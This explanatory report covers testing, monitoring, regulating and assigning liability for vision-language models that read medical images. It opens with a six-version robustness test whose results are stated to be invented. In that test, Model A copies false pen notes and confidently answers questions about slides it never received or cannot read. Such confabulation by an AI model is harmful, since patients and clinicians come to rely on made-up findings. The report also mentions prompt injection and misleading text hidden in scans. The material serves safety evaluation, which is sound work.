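Before a hospital starts using a model, it can test all of these weaknesses on one set of its own cases. Suppose it selects 200 slides of lymph nodes with routine pen marks, half of them with tumour, and asks "Does any node contain tumour?" Two pathologists establish the reference diagnosis from the tissue without reading the notes. The hospital then gives the model six versions of every case:

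- **Original image:** the slide as scanned, with its routine marks.
- **Mark removed:** the same slide, cleaned and scanned again.
- **True label:** the clean image with a correct note added.
- **False label:** the clean image with the opposite note, in the same place and handwriting.
- **Image removed:** the question alone.
- **Artefact added:** the clean image, blurred until pathologists consider it unreadable.

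The table shows invented results for two models. Each cell gives the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, and cases in which the model declined to answer or reported a problem.

| Version | Model A: right / wrong / declined | Model B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 180 / 18 / 2 | 180 / 12 / 8 |
| Mark removed | 128 / 68 / 4 | 174 / 16 / 10 |
| True label | 198 / 2 / 0 | 184 / 8 / 8 |
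| False label | 8 / 192 / 0 | 148 / 18 / 34 |
| Image removed | 98 / 98 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 194 |
| Artefact added | 103 / 91 / 6 | 14 / 12 / 174 |

Comparing the first two rows shows how much a model depends on the routine marks. Without them, Model A gives 52 fewer right answers and Model B gives six fewer, and Model B's drop could be due to chance. The hospital should also compare the answers case by case, because a net loss of six could mean that 20 answers became wrong and 14 became right.

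The two label rows both have a note in the same place, so the difference between them comes from what the note says. Model A copies the note almost every time. Model B gives 36 fewer right answers with a false label than with a true one, mostly because it declines more often. It makes only two more mistakes with a false label than with the clean image. It also gives ten more right answers with a true label than with the clean image, so it still uses correct notes to some extent.

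In the last two rows, the right response is to decline to answer. Model A answers 196 questions about slides it never received. Half of its answers are correct only because half of the slides contain tumour, so those correct answers should earn no credit. It also answers 194 questions about unreadable slides, while Model B answers 26.

Both models score 90% on the original images, so a hospital that measured only this would have no reason to prefer Model B. An average over all six versions would also be misleading, because it would count Model A's lucky guesses about missing and unreadable images as successes. B-Clean, which removes questions that models can answer without the image, wouldn't measure how either model responds to a false label.

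The hospital should run the test on the model alone, then again with masking, cropping and the quality check on. If masking works well, the results with a false label should be close to those with the mark removed. The quality check should stop most of the blurred images and few of the clean ones. A failure that never occurs in 200 cases could still affect up to about 1.5% of patients (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

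### What to record after launch

The results apply only to the scanners, software and habits the hospital had at the time. A new scanner may blur more slides, and a new colleague may write diagnoses where others wrote case numbers. For every case, the system should therefore store at least the exact image the model received and the versions of the model, prompt and scanner software.

| Record | What a change could mean |
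|---|---|
| Images refused, and the reason | A scanner fault or a problem in preparing slides |
| Text and marks found, and which ones the software covered | A new labelling habit or export setting |
| Answers that change when the software covers a mark | A model update that gives marks more weight |
| Cases in which the model declined to answer | A change in the prompt or answer format |
| The clinician's reading before and after seeing the answer | Growing reliance on the model, or growing distrust |

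The type of artefact can help locate the fault. Software by Borrecho and colleagues records the area of each type for every slide. They point out that folds come from cutting the tissue and air bubbles from mounting the cover glass. Blur can come from the scanner or the mounting material, so someone has to look at the slide to tell which.

If 67 severe slides out of 544 were typical for the Coimbra laboratory, chance alone would make the daily number vary by about eight. A day with more than 90 would be a good reason to inspect the scanner. The variation is probably somewhat larger in practice, because slides prepared together often share the same fault.

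The records can't reveal errors that none of the checks detect, so a pathologist should regularly re-examine a random sample of cases that raised no alarm, without seeing the model's answer. The hospital should also keep the 200 test cases and repeat the six-version test whenever the model, the prompt or a scanner changes.

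## What do laws, regulators and professional bodies require?

As of December 2026, regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom treat software sold to diagnose disease from images as a medical device. Their main rules don't explicitly require makers to test how misleading labels affect the software. The rules apply based on what a product is sold for, so they don't cover the general chatbots that much of the evidence on such labels comes from.

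### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions, which the FDA explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
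2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A vision-language model sold to find disease on X-rays does not meet the first condition, however well it explains its answers. The FDA also counts pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, as well as pictures taken for non-medical purposes if software analyses them for a medical purpose.

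The exemption depends partly on the type of input. In one of the FDA's examples, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this software if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the same software analysed the image itself, it would be a device under FDA oversight.

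This is reasonable if the written findings are correct. But in the hypothetical case of the man with the supposed scar, the agent got the false statement from two signed reports. An agent that read only the reports might avoid device review and still repeat the error.

The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had itself replaced the 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The statute is binding, but the FDA's recommendations for meeting it are not.

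### Automation bias and independent review

In the guidance, the FDA recognises that automation bias can cause both commission and omission errors. It expects these errors to be more common in urgent situations, when clinicians have little time to consider other information. Software meant for time-critical decisions therefore can't meet the fourth condition.

The FDA also recommends that exempt software warn users when input is missing, corrupted or unexpected. Such a warning would be very useful from a model that describes X-rays it never received, but the recommendation doesn't cover models that analyse images, because exempt software by definition doesn't do so.

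Image-reading software has its own rules, which vary by type. For programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, federal regulations require labelling that describes when the device may fail, such as when image quality is poor. Users are therefore warned about poor images in general, but the labelling requirement doesn't make the software flag a particular blurred scan.

### Has the FDA authorised a vision-language model?

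In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, seems to contradict this. It cites a product by UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that includes a language model under a clinician's supervision.

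The disagreement may be about definitions. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, and the FDA uses the term "generative AI-enabled device" only for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. Either way, UpDoc's software handles patient follow-up between visits, and neither source describes it as reading medical images.

The closest authorised product may be DeepHealth's chest X-ray software. The FDA cleared it in September 2026 through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. It detects and locates suspected abnormalities, but the announcement doesn't describe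 it as drafting reports.

Several AI tools that draft reports or read images have FDA breakthrough status, which doesn't permit sale. One is a chest X-ray model by Cognita, whose parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026), describes it as a generative vision-language model. Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* that its report drafter is still for investigational use only and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation.

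The same announcement reports that the drafts reduced reading time by 49% in a pilot study and contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. It does not report how often radiologists failed to remove a false finding from a draft, which a regulator would need to know to judge how well a radiologist's approval protects patients.

### What the FDA might test

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the members wanted makers to report error and hallucination rates, the severity of errors and stress test results. They also wanted users to know what information a device had used. For the "0/12" slide, this would mean telling the pathologist that the answer came from the note. That is hard to do reliably, because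 models that copy a false claim often cite the image as evidence.

The committee came close to discussing misleading labels in one exchange. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), committee member Jessica Jackson raised the possible manipulation of medical images. Bernardo Bizzo, who was presenting a radiology monitoring programme, replied that the data come from real clinical workflows that follow existing rules on authenticity. Those rules may reduce the risk of tampering, but they would not exclude a colleague's mistaken pen note, because the note is an authentic part of the slide.

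In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper with more detailed ideas. It proposes to assess a generative device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in more realistic settings. Innolitics lists ten areas for the tests, including these:

- **Staying within scope:** resistance to prompt injection and other attempts to push the device beyond its intended use.
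- **Calibration:** whether the device expresses false confidence.
- **Communication:** whether its answers encourage automation bias.
- **Robustness:** whether its answers hold up when testers repeat or rephrase a question or change the order of the inputs.

These tests would be a clear improvement, but a device could pass them and still copy a pen note. The prompt-injection test appears to target people trying to misuse the device, whereas a pathologist who writes "0/12" on a slide is using it normally. Innolitics' list doesn't mention tests with blurred or annotated images. The FDA wants to test the finished product as a hospital would use it, so the results would reflect any software that masks text or rejects poor images.

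The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted.

That is a good argument for unknown failures, but misleading labels are a known failure. If one answer in 1,000 repeated a false note and independent clinicians reviewed 500 random cases a month, their sample would contain no such answer in about 60% of months. Adding false labels to 200 test slides would reveal the weakness before any patient was at risk.

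The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The law firm Covington writes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy may still be months or years away, and that the FDA paper doesn't settle which generative functions count as devices.

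### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions falls into class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all these classes, an independent body must assess the maker's evidence or quality system before the product can carry the CE mark.

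The AI Act also applies. It classifies most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight, as Elnaeem (2026) notes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Article 14 requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

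Awareness of automation bias is a rather weak standard, since even the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did much worse with flawed advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness, but it doesn't require makers to show how many wrong outputs clinicians catch. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for diagnostic ones.

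Article 15 is more relevant to the images themselves. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to inputs designed to mislead the model. A false pen note could count as an inconsistency, and text hidden in a scan could count as a deliberately misleading input. The article doesn't prescribe tests for either, so much depends on the technical standards that makers follow.

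These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission first proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices through device law instead of applying the high-risk rules directly. If that proposal becomes law unchanged, Article 14 will not bind device makers directly.

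### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under the general rules for medical devices. In Great Britain, these are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer device regulation. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Article 14. Stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents took effect in Great Britain in June 2025.

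The MHRA is still working out what further rules AI needs. Its AI Airlock programme lets companies test products under supervision to find gaps in the current rules. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare.

### Guidance from the WHO and professional bodies

In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which include vision-language models. According to Elnaeem, the WHO warns in it against automation bias and against delegating clinical judgement without supervision. The WHO also recommends independent post-release audits of models in large-scale use. The guidance is not binding, but governments can adopt it.

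Professional standards can require marks that mislead models. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine asks for images to be labelled with the patient's identity, the facility, the date, the part of the body and the orientation. These labels help prevent mix-ups, so it would be better to store them separately from the image the model receives than to remove them altogether.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) stresses local acceptance testing, governance and continuous monitoring. It runs a programme that compares an AI tool's performance at individual sites with national benchmarks. Bizzo told the FDA committee that it was important to track clinically meaningful changes between a draft report and the final version. This shows which errors radiologists correct but not which ones they accept, because accepted errors leave the draft unchanged.

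The ACR and industry disagree about how much new regulation generative AI needs. In January 2025, the trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the ACR wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). A radiology AI manufacturer has since asked the FDA to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. The ACR's conditions for such an exemption include qualified users, more transparency and better FDA visibility into the exempt products, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

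Pathology has a well-established procedure for local testing. In its 2021 guideline on digital slides, the College of American Pathologists asks laboratories to compare diagnoses made on screen with those made under the microscope for at least 60 cases. This checks whether pathologists can work from scanned slides, but not whether a model bases its output on the tissue or the ink. A laboratory could add the six-version test to this comparison.

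### The rules compared

The table sets out the rules for a diagnostic imaging product. WHO and professional guidance is not included because it isn't legally binding.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with annotated or degraded images | No general rule names them. The FDA's discussion paper raises prompt injection. | No rule names a specific test. Article 15 of the AI Act will require resilience to errors and manipulated inputs. | The device rules name no specific test. |
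| Warnings to users | Labelling must cover risks and, for some imaging software, situations in which it may fail. | Instructions must cover limits and remaining risks. | Instructions must cover limits and necessary precautions. |
| Human oversight | It depends on the use that the FDA authorises. | Article 14 will require it by design, unless the Commission's proposal removes devices from its direct reach. | No general rule matches Article 14. |
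| Monitoring after launch | Makers must handle complaints. Further duties depend on the device. | Makers need a monitoring plan. | Makers need a monitoring plan. |
| Incident reports by makers | Usually within 30 days for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Within 15 days for serious incidents, 10 for deaths and 2 for serious public health threats | The same limits as in the EU |

Incident reporting works best when the harm is sudden and the device is an obvious possible cause. If a model copies "0/12" and the cancer returns three years later, the doctors will probably blame the disease or the pathologist. Nobody will report the software unless the hospital has kept the model's answer and the image it received.

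### General chatbots in the clinic

A clinician who uploads a scan to a general chatbot largely bypasses these checks. Under American law, software that analyses images is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Innolitics quotes the FDA's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." Whether software counts as a medical device under EU and UK law also depends on the maker's intended purpose.

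Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA oversight, MedTech Dive reports. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. No device regulator has checked these chatbots' accuracy on scans, and their makers can change the models without a device review. The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation, among other duties, but doesn't require them to test the models clinically.

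The pen-mark and dermatology experiments tested general models of this kind. Their failures are therefore strong evidence about what can happen when a clinician consults a chatbot, but weaker evidence about a regulated product with its own filters. A rule that applies only to medical devices would not help a clinician who pastes a screenshot into a chatbot in a browser.

A company that builds a medical product on a general model has to show that the whole product is safe, although it may know little about the model's training and may not control its updates. In its discussion paper, the FDA raises the idea of a voluntary file in which the model's developer could confidentially give the agency such information. The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes to the underlying model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled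 Medical Devices* (2026). In the EU, a hospital that sets up a general model to diagnose patients can itself take on the maker's duties.

### Is a clinician's review enough?

Nearly everyone in this debate wants a clinician to check the model's output. The FDA's committee called a trained human in the loop essential, and Harrison.ai and Aidoc promise that radiologists will approve every report. The case for this is strong, because a clinician can notice a pen note, ask for a new scan, and use information the model never received.

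There is disagreement about how much protection a clinician's signature gives. The FDA's committee said that training clinicians was important but not necessarily sufficient, and that human-like output could encourage overreliance. Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting. In reader studies, clinicians have repeatedly adopted some of the software's mistakes, so a regulator can't assume that a signature removes those mistakes.

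Clinicians can also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Suppose one model is wrong in 4% of cases and clinicians catch 70% of its errors. A better model is wrong in 2% of cases, but clinicians trust it more and catch 40% of its errors. With either model, clinicians miss an AI error in 1.2% of cases (4% × 0.3 and 2% × 0.6). A regulator that tested only the models would see the error rate halve, although just as many errors would reach patients.

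Regulators could settle much of the argument by asking makers to measure how often clinicians using the product catch errors. A reader study with planted errors, including false labels and missing images, would show how well clinicians perform with the product in the time they normally have. For exempt software, the FDA requires that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for advice, which is a good principle. For images, an independent review has to include looking at the image itself, because the model's stated reasons may be as wrong as its conclusion.

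### Who is liable?

For now, accountability for imaging reports rests mostly with people and institutions. Elnaeem writes that no framework transfers any share of it to software, and legal analyses consistently place it with the human operator and the supervising clinician. Who is accountable varies by country. In the United States, the interpreting physician signs the final report, while in the United Kingdom, suitably qualified sonographers can sign their own ultrasound reports.

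In a negligence case, American and British courts generally ask whether the clinician met the standard of a competent colleague. They apply this standard whether the clinician followed the software or overrode it, so neither choice settles the case by itself. A pathologist who accepted "0/12" without examining the nodes would have a weak defence. One who examined them carefully but misjudged an ambiguous deposit would have a better one, since competent doctors also make mistakes.

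Clinicians also take a legal risk when they override a correct answer. If the model flags a tumour and the pathologist dismisses it, the patient's lawyer can use the stored output as evidence. A clinician who fears this may follow the software when in doubt, which would reinforce automation bias. A short note on why the clinician disagreed would help the defence and any later review of the software.

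A patient's claim against the clinician is weak when the clinician couldn't see what caused the error, such as a word hidden in a file's metadata. The patient may have a better case against the hospital that set up the system or the company that made it. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding approval process. It generally doesn't block claims over devices cleared through the 510(k) process, which most AI imaging software has used.

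The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against makers easier. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software as a product. Patients harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was negligent, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive doesn't change the clinician's liability, so a patient harmed by a copied pen note may have claims against both the maker and the clinician.
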